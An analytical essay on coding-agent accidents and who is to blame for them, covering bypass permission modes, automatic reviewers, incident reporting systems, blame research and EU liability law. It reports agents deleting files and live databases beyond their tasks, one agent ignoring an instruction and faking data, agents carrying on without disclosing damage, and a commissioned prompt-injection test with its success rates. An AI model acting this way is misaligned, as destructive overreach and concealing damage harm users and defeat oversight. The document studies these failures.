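Designers can keep full access and still block a few actions that almost nobody wants an agent to take, such as deleting the root of a drive. An expert who wants to erase a disk can type the command personally. OpenAI did this in August, when it added protections against deletion to Codex but kept full access. The blocked actions have to stay few, because an expert who keeps running into a limit will look for a way to disable it too. Experts also need their stricter settings to stay in place, as the Cursor user who lost a database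 found.

Finally, vendors profit from removing prompts. Trębacz and colleagues mention "large productivity costs" in their argument for Auto-review. Anthropic also used its announcement to compare itself with OpenAI. In a test Anthropic commissioned, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in what they read. None of the attempts succeeded, while 5.83% of the same attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. The test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

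This motive is a reason to check the vendors' figures, but it doesn't make the design wrong. When most users approve prompts by reflex, replacing the prompts helps both the company's revenue and the customer's safety. These interests conflict when a prompt would have been useful, such as before an agent changes a live system. Anthropic's behaviour here is mixed but fairly creditable. It published the 17% miss rate, calling it "the honest number", and stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation, so they don't save money by turning it off. But it also made the reviewer the default for people who had never changed a setting, some of whom had been reading their prompts.

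## How the explanation chosen changes incident reports and shared learning

Railway made deletions through its API reversible only after a second customer had lost a volume. If a customer caused the first loss by not reading the documentation, Railway had nothing to fix, but if the API caused it, every other customer, including PocketOS, faced the same danger.

A loss at one company can prevent a loss at another only if the person affected reports it, the vendor investigates, somebody records the circumstances where others can find them, and other vendors act. A finding of user error can stop this process at any of these steps. The evidence for this is better in aviation and IT security than in the case of AI agents, where one part of this account is wrong.

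### Where a report can stop

People who expect blame have a reason to keep quiet. When Tassos M and Matt Shumer posted about their losses, strangers told them it was their own fault. Such replies probably deter some people from posting, but nobody has measured how many users of coding agents lose files and say nothing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, suggests other reasons for silence. Employers' confidentiality rules may prevent developers from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was worth reporting. The incidents that do get reported are therefore probably the dramatic ones.

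Research on IT security supports this. *Learning from safety science* (2025) lists underreporting, a lack of reporting channels and uncertainty about what to report among the field's problems with incident reporting. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity “Near Misses”* adds fear of civil and regulatory liability. An employee whose agent has taken down a service may have similar worries. The Kiro outage became public two months after it happened, through anonymous sources.

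This silence is harmful because automated monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

If a report does reach the vendor, the vendor may blame the person who sent it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI. When journalists or regulators obtained a statement from the company responsible, the company often blamed a third party or the user. For example, after a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could have tailored it to their own practice. Richards and colleagues found only five official responses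 that companies had volunteered, none of which explained what the company had learned or would do differently. The database depends on news coverage, so these proportions may not hold for incidents in general. OpenAI's response to the July deletions was more forthcoming than most of the responses in the study.

The two main public databases both describe the July deletions as something the AI did, although a database might be expected to file a loss blamed on user error as misuse. Neither database's entry on Shumer's case mentions full access mode.

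Finally, other vendors have to learn from the case. In late 2025, an agent in Google's product deleted the wrong target during routine cleanup, and an agent in OpenAI's product did the same in July 2026. It's unclear whether a good report on the first case would have prevented the second. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, and a report from Harvard's Belfer Center concluded that the IT industry as a whole lacks strong processes for drawing lessons from incidents and publishing them.

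Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that only the EU and California had passed AI-specific reporting duties that applied by May 2026, with New York to follow in 2027. The two American laws apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. A photographer's wiped drive would probably fall outside all of these laws.

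### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had made the same error six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began the following year. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the system's creation to the lack of information sharing that the crash investigation revealed.

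The system takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else. Its main design choice was to have NASA collect them instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA staff return the strip that identifies the reporter, usually keep no copy, and delete details that could reveal who was involved. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA without names.

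Reporters get two kinds of protection, and the difference matters for anyone who deliberately turned off a safeguard:

- The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. This applies to deliberate violations too.
- If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may record the violation but will impose no fine or suspension, provided the person filed a report within ten days, had no violation in the previous five years, and did not act deliberately.

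Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA forwards accident reports to the crash investigators with the names still attached.

Under rules closely copied from aviation, Tassos's wiped drive would count as an accident, which the reporting system would exclude. The system would collect close calls, such as when a user notices and refuses a command aimed at the root of a drive. A programmer who had a close call in bypass mode could report it without the report being used as evidence against them. But if their employer found out another way, they would get no waiver of penalties, because they chose the mode deliberately. The rules would therefore give the least protection to people who deliberately switch safeguards off, whose reasons are the most worth knowing.

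The penalties also differ, since no regulator fines someone for using YOLO mode. Users risk ridicule, a refused support request or trouble at work, and only an employer can waive the last. The case for an independent recipient applies better here, because a vendor that receives a report of lost files has a commercial interest in finding that the user caused the loss.

Automatic reviewers can also provide records of close calls. OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, which left a record of possible near misses without anyone having to admit to them. A vendor could publish the types of command its reviewer blocks without naming customers. These records would not cover users in full bypass mode, where no reviewer is running.

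It is hard to establish whether ASRS has made flying safer, despite its reputation. Sveen, Sarriegi and Gonzalez, who studied how information security could borrow such systems, credit it with considerable success but note that other incident learning systems have failed. Richards and colleagues write that commercial aviation has become much safer over several decades and that shared databases have received much of the credit. Their main example is the crash investigators' database, which relies on long inquiries by specialist teams. Aircraft, radar and training also improved over those decades, so it is difficult to isolate how much reporting contributed.

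The reports can't show how common a hazard is, either. According to AOPA, pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, so the number of reports depends partly on how much pilots fear a penalty. FAA's *Business Rules* states that fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. ASRS is better at revealing that a hazard exists, and Railway's other customers needed to know that in April.

### Blameless reviews in software operations

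After an outage at a software company, the engineers involved write a timeline, list the conditions that contributed and agree on repairs, each with an owner and a deadline. In a blameless review, managers promise not to punish anyone for an honest account. John Allspaw popularised the practice in a 2012 essay while at the online marketplace Etsy. In Google's version, described in its 2016 book on site reliability engineering, reviewers are expected to apply the principle of local rationality by assuming that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

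A review of the Kiro outage would list "the employee had broader permissions than expected" near the top of the timeline. The reviewers would then ask who granted the permissions, what the engineer believed they allowed, and why no check found the mismatch. Amazon may have done this internally before it introduced peer review for production access.

Most of the evidence that these reviews work comes from companies that use them. Those companies probably also invest more in testing and monitoring, so a lower outage rate would not show that the reviews were responsible. It is easier to believe that the reviews produce more complete incident reports, because engineers who fear dismissal will leave things out.

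Critics argue that a review can become so careful to avoid blame that it omits decisions by management. Suppose an agent's faulty change reaches customers at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the chief technology officer had told staff to double their output. A reviewer could write that "the change received no human review" and recommend a better automated check. The reviewer would avoid blaming the engineer, but would also leave out the output target and the company's decision to approve changes automatically. The people who set the target may also approve the review, and a junior engineer has little reason to mention the target.

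A possible cause can also be removed from a document before the meeting starts. Someone at Amazon deleted the reference to AI that CNBC reported on, so the final document gave readers no sign that anyone had considered AI as a factor in the outages.

The remedy is to record the role of the person who made each decision. An entry such as "The head of engineering set a target of twice as many merged changes in June" identifies a cause that someone can reconsider, and it doesn't have to include an accusation of negligence. A harder problem is that companies usually keep these incident reviews private, so competitors may learn nothing from even an excellent one.

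### The study of 290 public reports

The largest public collection of agent accidents is in the YoloFS paper, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It contains 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code, with 97 reports, and Codex, with 61.

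The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses not shown to have caused harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and attacks, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. About 42% of cases involved harm outside the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of victims could not fully recover what they lost. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so an agent's own summary of its work is a poor basis for an incident report. Most users noticed the damage at once, but about 10% found out later.

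The rules for including and labelling reports affect how much blame can fall on users. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. This is sensible in a study of agents exceeding their instructions, but it removes one of the clearest kinds of user error. The only causes they list under the user are automatic approval and approval prompts too uninformative to judge. Careless instructions and employers' targets have no categories of their own. DIZH's *One wrong click and the company is broke?*, a Swiss summary of research on cybersecurity incidents, describes the same problem in that field, where investigators tend to find the kind of cause they set out to look for and then fix that one.

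The label researchers choose can change who appears to be at fault. An earlier version of the study lists 130 reports under "Misconfiguration", meaning that a policy was missing, too loose or too strict. The published version also has a group of 130 reports, but calls it "Rigid policy". The first label suggests that somebody set the tool up badly, while the second suggests that its maker designed it badly.

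The study's figure of 80 automatically approved reports is also an imprecise measure of bypass mode. According to the earlier version, the figure combines YOLO mode, standing permission for a command, and approval fatigue. These are different decisions, since users with approval fatigue had left the prompts on and were still answering them.

In some cases the researchers recorded why a protection was off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A designer can act on that explanation, for example by letting the agent delete only duplicates.

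### What the incident databases record

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news and uses AI to summarise them. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* attributes the July deletions to the system's "malfunction and misalignment". The entry lists economic harm and gives the system's task as "content generation", which does not fit well with an agent running commands on someone's computer. It does not give the permission mode, the product's default mode or anyone's reason for changing the default.

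The same pattern appears in other entries. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the loss to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. It doesn't mention that Railway carried out deletions immediately or that a token allowed them. The summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is also mainly about the agent's disobedience. The agent deleted the live database of SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin after he had told it not to alter code.

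Blaming the agent is kinder to the user, but it can leave other vendors just as poorly informed. A rival company that reads about a malfunction in GPT-5.6 may conclude that its own model is fine. If it read that a cleanup command had run without a sandbox or a check on its target, it could test its own product for the same gaps.

The AI Incident Database, whose editors review news reports that the public submits, gives more detail. Its entry on Shumer's loss, *Incident 1671*, mentions a "high-autonomy Ultra mode" but not full access or the missing sandbox. It lists Shumer both as the person harmed and as a deployer, the database's term for whoever is responsible for a system in use, but doesn't record what he had switched off.

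The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* reports that the address Bruno Lemos's project used for its test database pointed to the live one, which OpenAI's explanation left out. Lemos had asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command that emptied the users table. An ordinary test script could have done the same damage, so any company with such an address in its files has a reason to check it, whichever agent it uses. But this entry doesn't record the permission mode either.

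The two databases also count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Shumer and Lemos, based on the same four articles, while the OECD covers multiple developers' losses in one entry. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and concluded that some uncertainty in such records is unavoidable. The permission mode is easier to establish, because the user or the vendor can usually look it up.

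### What users and vendors publish

Forum posts can be more informative than either database. One post from March 2026 in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* begins with the date, time, application, model, operating system and mode ("Local / Full Access"). In another post, the user who lost 240 gigabytes gave his reason for turning on full access. Neither account is independently confirmed, and people who have just lost their files may misremember what they clicked. Still, the two posts contain most of what a designer would want to know first.

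Vendors can check such accounts against their own records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets staff find the activity log. But the researchers argue that developers have poor incentives to share what they find. OpenAI's July statement, as Willison reproduced it, is based on "a handful of reports" and gives no counts.

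Anthropic has published more numbers, including the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but not the number of accidents in each mode.

| Source | Permission mode | Default setting | Reason for the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | Partly; 80 reports grouped as automatically approved | For six products, but not for each report | Too many prompts in general; specific reasons in some cases |
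| OECD's entry on the July deletions | No | No | No |
| AI Incident Database, Shumer and Lemos | No, apart from "Ultra mode" | No | No |
| Posts on OpenAI's forum | Yes, in the best posts | Rarely | Sometimes |
| OpenAI's July statement | Yes, as the most common one | No | No |
| Anthropic's published figures | For sessions, but not for accidents | Yes | Approval fatigue in general |

### How much riskier is bypass mode?

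Even if an incident database always recorded the agent's mode, a raw count of incidents would not show how dangerous bypass mode is. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such a count combines how likely people are to report incidents, how much the system is used, and how much harm occurs per unit of use. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately, as epidemiologists do.

Suppose users report 100 deletions in a month, 80 of them in bypass mode. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the 25% share of sessions in bypass mode, which matches Anthropic's figure for Claude Code.

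| | Bypass mode | Other modes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Sessions | 250,000 | 750,000 | |
| Deletions per 100,000 sessions | 32 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Actions by the agent | 60 million | 40 million | |
| Deletions per million actions | 1.33 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

A bypass session is 12 times as likely to end in a deletion. But in this example it also contains 4.5 times as many actions, because the agent never stops to wait for approval. Each action is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely to delete something it shouldn't.

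Both ratios are correct, but one compares risk per session and the other risk per action. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run unattended should consider the risk of the whole session, while a vendor that wants to know whether prompts and sandboxes stop dangerous commands should start with the risk per action. But the per-action ratio reflects both the effect of the mode and the kind of work people use it for. If half the bypass actions took place in disposable containers, where a deletion does no harm and nobody reports it, the ratio for the remaining actions would be 5.3.

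Embarrassment can distort the result just as much. If people in bypass mode were half as likely as others to report a loss, the true ratio per action would be 5.3 instead of 2.7. If they were twice as likely, perhaps because their losses were more dramatic, it would be 1.3. A culture of blame can therefore make bypass mode look safer than it is by discouraging the people who used it from reporting their losses.

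In the 290-report study, 80 reports (28%) fall under automatic approval, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from this that the mode makes no difference, because the 28% covers 13 products, includes approval fatigue, and counts weaknesses that had not harmed anyone.

Trends in incident reports also need careful interpretation. Mengesha and colleagues call a harm "concentrating" when it affects fewer people but grows worse for those still exposed. This could happen with bypass mode after Claude Code changed its default in August. If casual users moved to auto mode while those who run agents all night kept using bypass mode, the number of deletions per bypass session would rise even though the mode itself had not become more dangerous.

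### What a useful report would contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an attack against an agent should include. Much of the list would also suit accidents. The paper distinguishes the autonomy a product's design allows from the autonomy the agent had at the time, which comes close to recording the permission mode, but the list has no field for the default setting or for the reason somebody changed it. The table below adds both, along with other facts that mattered in the 2025 and 2026 cases.

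| Field | What to record | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, version, model and operating system | User, vendor |
| Safeguards in effect | Permission mode, sandbox, automatic reviewer and any matching allow-rule when the harmful command ran | Vendor's log, user's settings |
| Default | What would have been on if nobody had changed anything | Vendor |
| Change | Who or what changed the setting, and when: the user, an administrator, the agent or a software fault | User, administrator, vendor |
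| Reason | Sandbox error, too many prompts, unattended run, deadline or target, habit, other, or unknown | User |
| Alternatives | Whether a safer setting would have allowed the task | User, vendor |
| Action | The task requested, the exact command, its actual target, and what any prompt displayed | Vendor's log |
| Access | The credentials the agent used, what they permitted, and who had issued them | Employer, hosting company |
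| Recovery | What was lost, and whether backups or an undo period restored it | User, hosting company |
| Exposure | Sessions and actions in each mode over the same period | Vendor |

No single party can fill in the whole form. The vendor knows how many sessions ran in each mode. Ezell and colleagues note that users may be the ones who know other details, such as which permissions and accounts they gave the agent, and suggest that vendors ask users to volunteer this information, as many software makers do after a crash. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. This would suit agent accidents well if the mandatory reports included the exposure figures.

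A full log can contain passwords, customers' data and a company's source code. Ezell and colleagues would put an edited log in the report and have the vendor keep the complete one for investigators. Anthropic's usual retention period was 30 days when they wrote, so the complete log may be deleted before a user discovers a loss. For the shared version, Pustozerova and colleagues favour broad categories over free text, since a detailed story can identify a company even without its name. The list of reasons in the table would fit that approach.

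People may still choose the most respectable reason on the list. A user who turned on full access out of impatience might report a sandbox error instead. The vendor's log can help check this, because a real sandbox failure should appear in it shortly before the setting changed.

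## When the operator is fairly held responsible

Even a complete incident report would leave people arguing about whose fault an accident was, because that question combines four others:

- What caused the harm?
- Who could have prevented it most cheaply?
- Who deserves blame?
- Who should pay?

The questions of who caused a loss, who could most easily have prevented it, who is to blame and who pays can have different answers. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the causes included the agent's request, a token that could do more than Crane realised, and Railway's practice of carrying out such requests at once. Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily, because a period for undoing deletions would protect all its customers. How much Crane is to blame depends on what he knew, or should have known, about the token. Who pays depends on contracts and the law, and it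 isn't always the person or company to blame.

The cheapest way to prevent a loss also depends on the kind of loss. If 10,000 users each spent two hours setting up a container to protect their home folder, it would cost them $2 million at $100 an hour. If the vendor could build a check on deletions for $200,000, it would make sense for the vendor to build it, even if every user who had lost files was careless. But a vendor often can't tell which of a customer's databases is live. The customer's own engineer can, and might need only half an hour, or $50, to give the agent a read-only role.

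### The case for blaming the operator

Blaming the operator is most reasonable when they saw a clear warning, understood the choice, had the expertise to judge the risk, had a safer option that would have worked, and put other people's property in danger.

Operators who were warned, understood the risk and had relevant expertise have in effect consented to it. A professional programmer who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` accepts a risk in exchange for speed, and can't easily complain if harm results. The best excuse is that no safer option was available, and automatic reviewers have removed that excuse for many users.

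Harm to other people matters most of the five. Someone who loses their own files already bears the consequences of the decision, so blame adds little. Customers whose records disappear never saw the warning, didn't choose the mode and gained nothing from the faster work. Holding operators responsible for such losses also gives them more reason to restrict the agent's credentials or make a backup.

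In law, as Reason (1997) explains in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a reckless person deliberately takes an unjustifiable risk. A surgeon knows that a patient may die, but isn't reckless if the operation is worth the risk. By the same standard, whether an operator was reckless to turn off prompts depends on how likely a serious loss was and what the operator stood to gain. Negligence requires less. An operator who never thought about the danger can still be negligent if a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen it.

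### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human in this way protects the technology at that person's expense.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators deliberately overrode a safeguard by shutting off emergency pumps that had started automatically. They thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page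 headline.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever it was driving. With those features on, the car would probably have stopped in time. The local police chief nonetheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault. When Elish wrote, the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone, faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter, even though it was the company that had disabled the safety features.

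Elish doesn't think operators are always wrongly blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians couldn't see. The press learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that people are most likely to wrongly blame the operator right after a well-publicised accident. Strangers replied to Tassos M and Matt Shumer at that point.

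Her idea best fits a user who left the prompts on and approved one dangerous command among hundreds. The log would show that this user authorised the deletion, although approving prompts is a weak form of control. Someone who turns on bypass mode also has little control over which commands the agent will propose, but may have a great deal of control over what those commands can reach. It would be unfair to blame that person for the model's mistaken command, but it may be fair to blame them for letting the agent reach a customer database.

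Elish selected accidents that illustrate her concept, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She was also writing about public perceptions, not legal liability.

### How people divide blame between drivers and cars

Awad and Levine (2020) tested whether people judge humans and machines differently for the same mistake. In the first of five studies, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

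Each participant read two stories in which a pedestrian died. In one, the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. In the other, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. A second study, with 779 people, added ordinary and fully automated cars.

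The table gives average ratings of blame and causal responsibility combined, from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. The last row comes from the second study, in which some participants rated the car and others rated its maker.

| Main driver | Second driver | Who made a mistake | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
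|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Machine | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | Human only | 87 | 16 |
| Machine | None; the human is a passenger | Machine only | 33 | 76 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, people rated the human's blame 16 to 24 points higher than the machine's, mainly because they were more lenient towards a machine that shared control with a human. When two machines shared control and both failed, each received a blame rating of about 68.

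Awad and Levine warn that juries could therefore be too lenient towards carmakers when a driver was also at fault. Their later results weaken this prediction. The gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 points when 375 people read a realistic newspaper story, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people who read such stories. The national sample is the best guide to American opinion, and a difference that small might not affect many verdicts. Jurors would also hear far more evidence than a short story contains.

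A coding agent with its prompts on resembles a car that drives while a human monitors it. If the results carry over, people would blame a user who approved a bad command somewhat more than the agent or its maker. None of the studies covers a human who has chosen to stop monitoring. The passenger in the fully automated car received a rating of 33 without having disabled anything, so a user in bypass mode would probably receive a higher one.

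### Judging the choice instead of the outcome

A just culture is a policy that treats honest error, risky habits and recklessness differently. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring the idea into hospitals, described three categories in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US patient safety website:

- **Human error** is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit. A user who clicks "approve" when they meant to reject a command has made one.
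- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut that the person believes is justified. Marx's example is a nurse who doesn't check a patient's identity twice because she knows who the patient is. He recommends coaching and better system design.
- **Reckless behaviour** means choosing to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Marx considers punishment appropriate here.

Marx holds people accountable for the risks they choose to take, whether or not anyone comes to harm. He criticised hospitals that ignored a dangerous shortcut until it injured a patient, then sought to punish the last person involved. An employer makes the same mistake by disciplining the one engineer whose agent deleted a database while ignoring five others who work the same way.

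Reason's 1997 book includes a decision tree for judging an unsafe act. Without its questions about drugs and alcohol, it has roughly these steps:

1. **Did the person intend the harm?** If so, the matter probably belongs in court.
2. **Did they knowingly break a safety rule?** If so, investigators ask whether the rule was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good rule may be reckless. If the rule was unworkable, the problem lies more with the system.
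3. **Would a comparable person have done the same?** Reason took this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine someone with similar training and experience who saw events as they unfolded. They can also ask colleagues whether they are sure they would have acted differently. If the answer is probably not, blame is inappropriate.
4. **If a comparable person would have acted differently, does poor training or inexperience explain why?** If not, the person may have been negligent.
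5. **Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?** This may show that they need training or a different job, but it doesn't make them more to blame for this act.

Reason estimated that at least 90% of unsafe acts are blameless. He still defended punishing the few reckless people, because their colleagues usually know who they are, lose faith in the rules when recklessness goes unpunished, and may be the next to get hurt.

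Employers have used similar tests. British Airways told its flight crews that it would consider discipline only for risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013) takes investigators through tests of deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history, which lead to recommended actions for both the employee and their manager.

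One weakness of the substitution test is that it measures what is normal, and a dangerous shortcut can be normal. About a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so many users could truthfully say that their peers do the same. That is a good reason not to single one of them out, but it doesn't make the practice safe. The result also depends on which peers investigators choose. Tassos would probably pass if compared with other photographers, but he might fail if compared with professional programmers.

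### Who draws the line

Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argued that such questions can't settle whether someone is to blame, because somebody still has to decide, after the accident, whether a rule was workable or what a reasonable person would have done. Even the word "violation" implies that the rule was right and the worker was wrong. He thought organisations should worry less about where the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour lies and more about who draws it.

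Marx's own categories have changed. His 2001 guide for hospital executives used four, according to PSNet's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"*: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. By 2019 he was describing five, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021). An employee who used bypass mode against company policy committed a knowing violation under the 2001 list, but the same act could be at-risk behaviour that called only for coaching under the 2007 list.

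When prosecutors decide which errors are culpable, people may stop sharing information. Dekker cites a 50% drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a fatal 1995 crash and charged the pilots with manslaughter. Other pilots soon began disabling their recorders, a safety device, because they feared blame.

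Dekker wants people to be held accountable, but he distinguishes backward-looking accountability, which punishes them, from forward-looking accountability, in which the people involved explain what happened and take responsibility for fixing it. He suggests that a safety department outside the employee's chain of command should handle incidents, with help from people who do the same job as the employee.

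He also concedes that negligence can be judged, sometimes easily. His objection is most serious when the judge has something to lose. Amazon was in that position when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error, because its own product and access controls were both involved. A panel that included engineers from outside the team would have been more credible.

### Three invented users

A programmer runs an agent in bypass mode inside a disposable container that holds a copy of her code and no passwords. The agent deletes everything, and she starts again from the original. She has broken no rule, and OpenAI's documentation recommends full access in a suitable container. Most careful programmers would do the same, so she easily passes the substitution test. If she had forgotten that the container was connected to her real documents folder and lost those documents, her error would be a lapse,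 and the remedy would be a tool that makes such connections obvious.

One afternoon, a freelance designer gives an AI agent full access on his laptop because the sandbox keeps crashing. The agent then deletes his home folder, including a client's files. He ignored a warning, but the safer setting didn't work, and the developer of roborev made a similar choice. He probably passes the substitution test for that afternoon, and in Marx's terms his choice is at-risk behaviour at worst.

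Some details could make the operator more responsible. If an automatic reviewer was available and worked on his computer, he had a better option than full access. If he left full access on for three months after the vendor had fixed the sandbox, the crash no longer explains his choice. The client's files also required more care than his own, and a backup would have taken little effort.

An engineer at a hotel booking company turns on bypass mode on the live system so she can finish before lunch. A clear company rule forbids this, and the company provides a working test copy and a working automatic reviewer. The agent deletes the bookings. She knowingly broke a good rule and endangered other people's property for a small personal gain, so Reason's steps classify her act as a possible reckless violation. If her colleagues normally follow the rule, she also fails the substitution test.

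Before punishing her, the company has to check that the rule was enforced in practice. If half the team ignored it every week and their manager knew, she was following local practice. Marx argues that when an organisation tolerates violations, an act that would have been reckless becomes an at-risk one. An emergency, such as an outage that the approved tools couldn't fix, would also change the assessment.

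Even if the engineer deserves a severe penalty, the company should also remove the agent's permission to delete bookings. That would protect the company if another engineer ignored the rule.

### Who pays under the law in December 2026

Compensation can be handled separately from blame. Marx points to New Zealand, where people injured by a medical error apply to a public compensation scheme instead of suing the doctor, and a regulator deals with reckless doctors. No comparable scheme exists for deleted files, so compensation depends mainly on contracts and liability law.

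Software companies commonly supply products "as is" under their terms of use and cap what they will pay if a product fails. EU product liability law limits the effect of such terms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products. Courts may therefore have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

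The directive treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news summary, notes that the directive's preamble counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A person seeking compensation has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

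In deciding this, a court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, the needs of its intended users and its "reasonably foreseeable use". The European Commission had proposed "use and misuse", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022). The final article omits "misuse", which may help manufacturers a little, but the court must still consider everything relevant. A vendor would also struggle to call bypass mode unforeseeable when it had built and documented the mode and counted its users.

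A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Deleting a home folder instead of a temporary one looks like such a malfunction, though the vendor can try to rebut the presumption. The vendor may also have to disclose relevant evidence, possibly including the agent's logs. A later, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so vendors have less reason to fear that a repair will be treated as an admission of a defect.

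The operator's choice matters most under Article 13, which lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Someone who turned on full access after a clear warning could therefore lose some or all of a claim, while someone who did so because the sandbox was broken would have a better argument. The manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed. Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability through its terms of use.

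The largest gap in the directive's coverage is for work-related losses. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers the loss of data only if the data are "not used for professional purposes". It excludes physical property only if the property is used exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both work and personal purposes is better protected than a folder used for both. The table assumes that a defect in the agent caused each loss.

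| What the agent deleted | Claim against the agent's maker under the directive |
|---|---|
| Family photos, with default settings | Yes |
| Family photos, with full access on | Yes, but the court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's fault |
| A freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer used them for work |
| A company's booking database | No, because a company is not a natural person |
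| A private customer's photos on a company's server | Probably, and a mistake by the company would not reduce the maker's liability |

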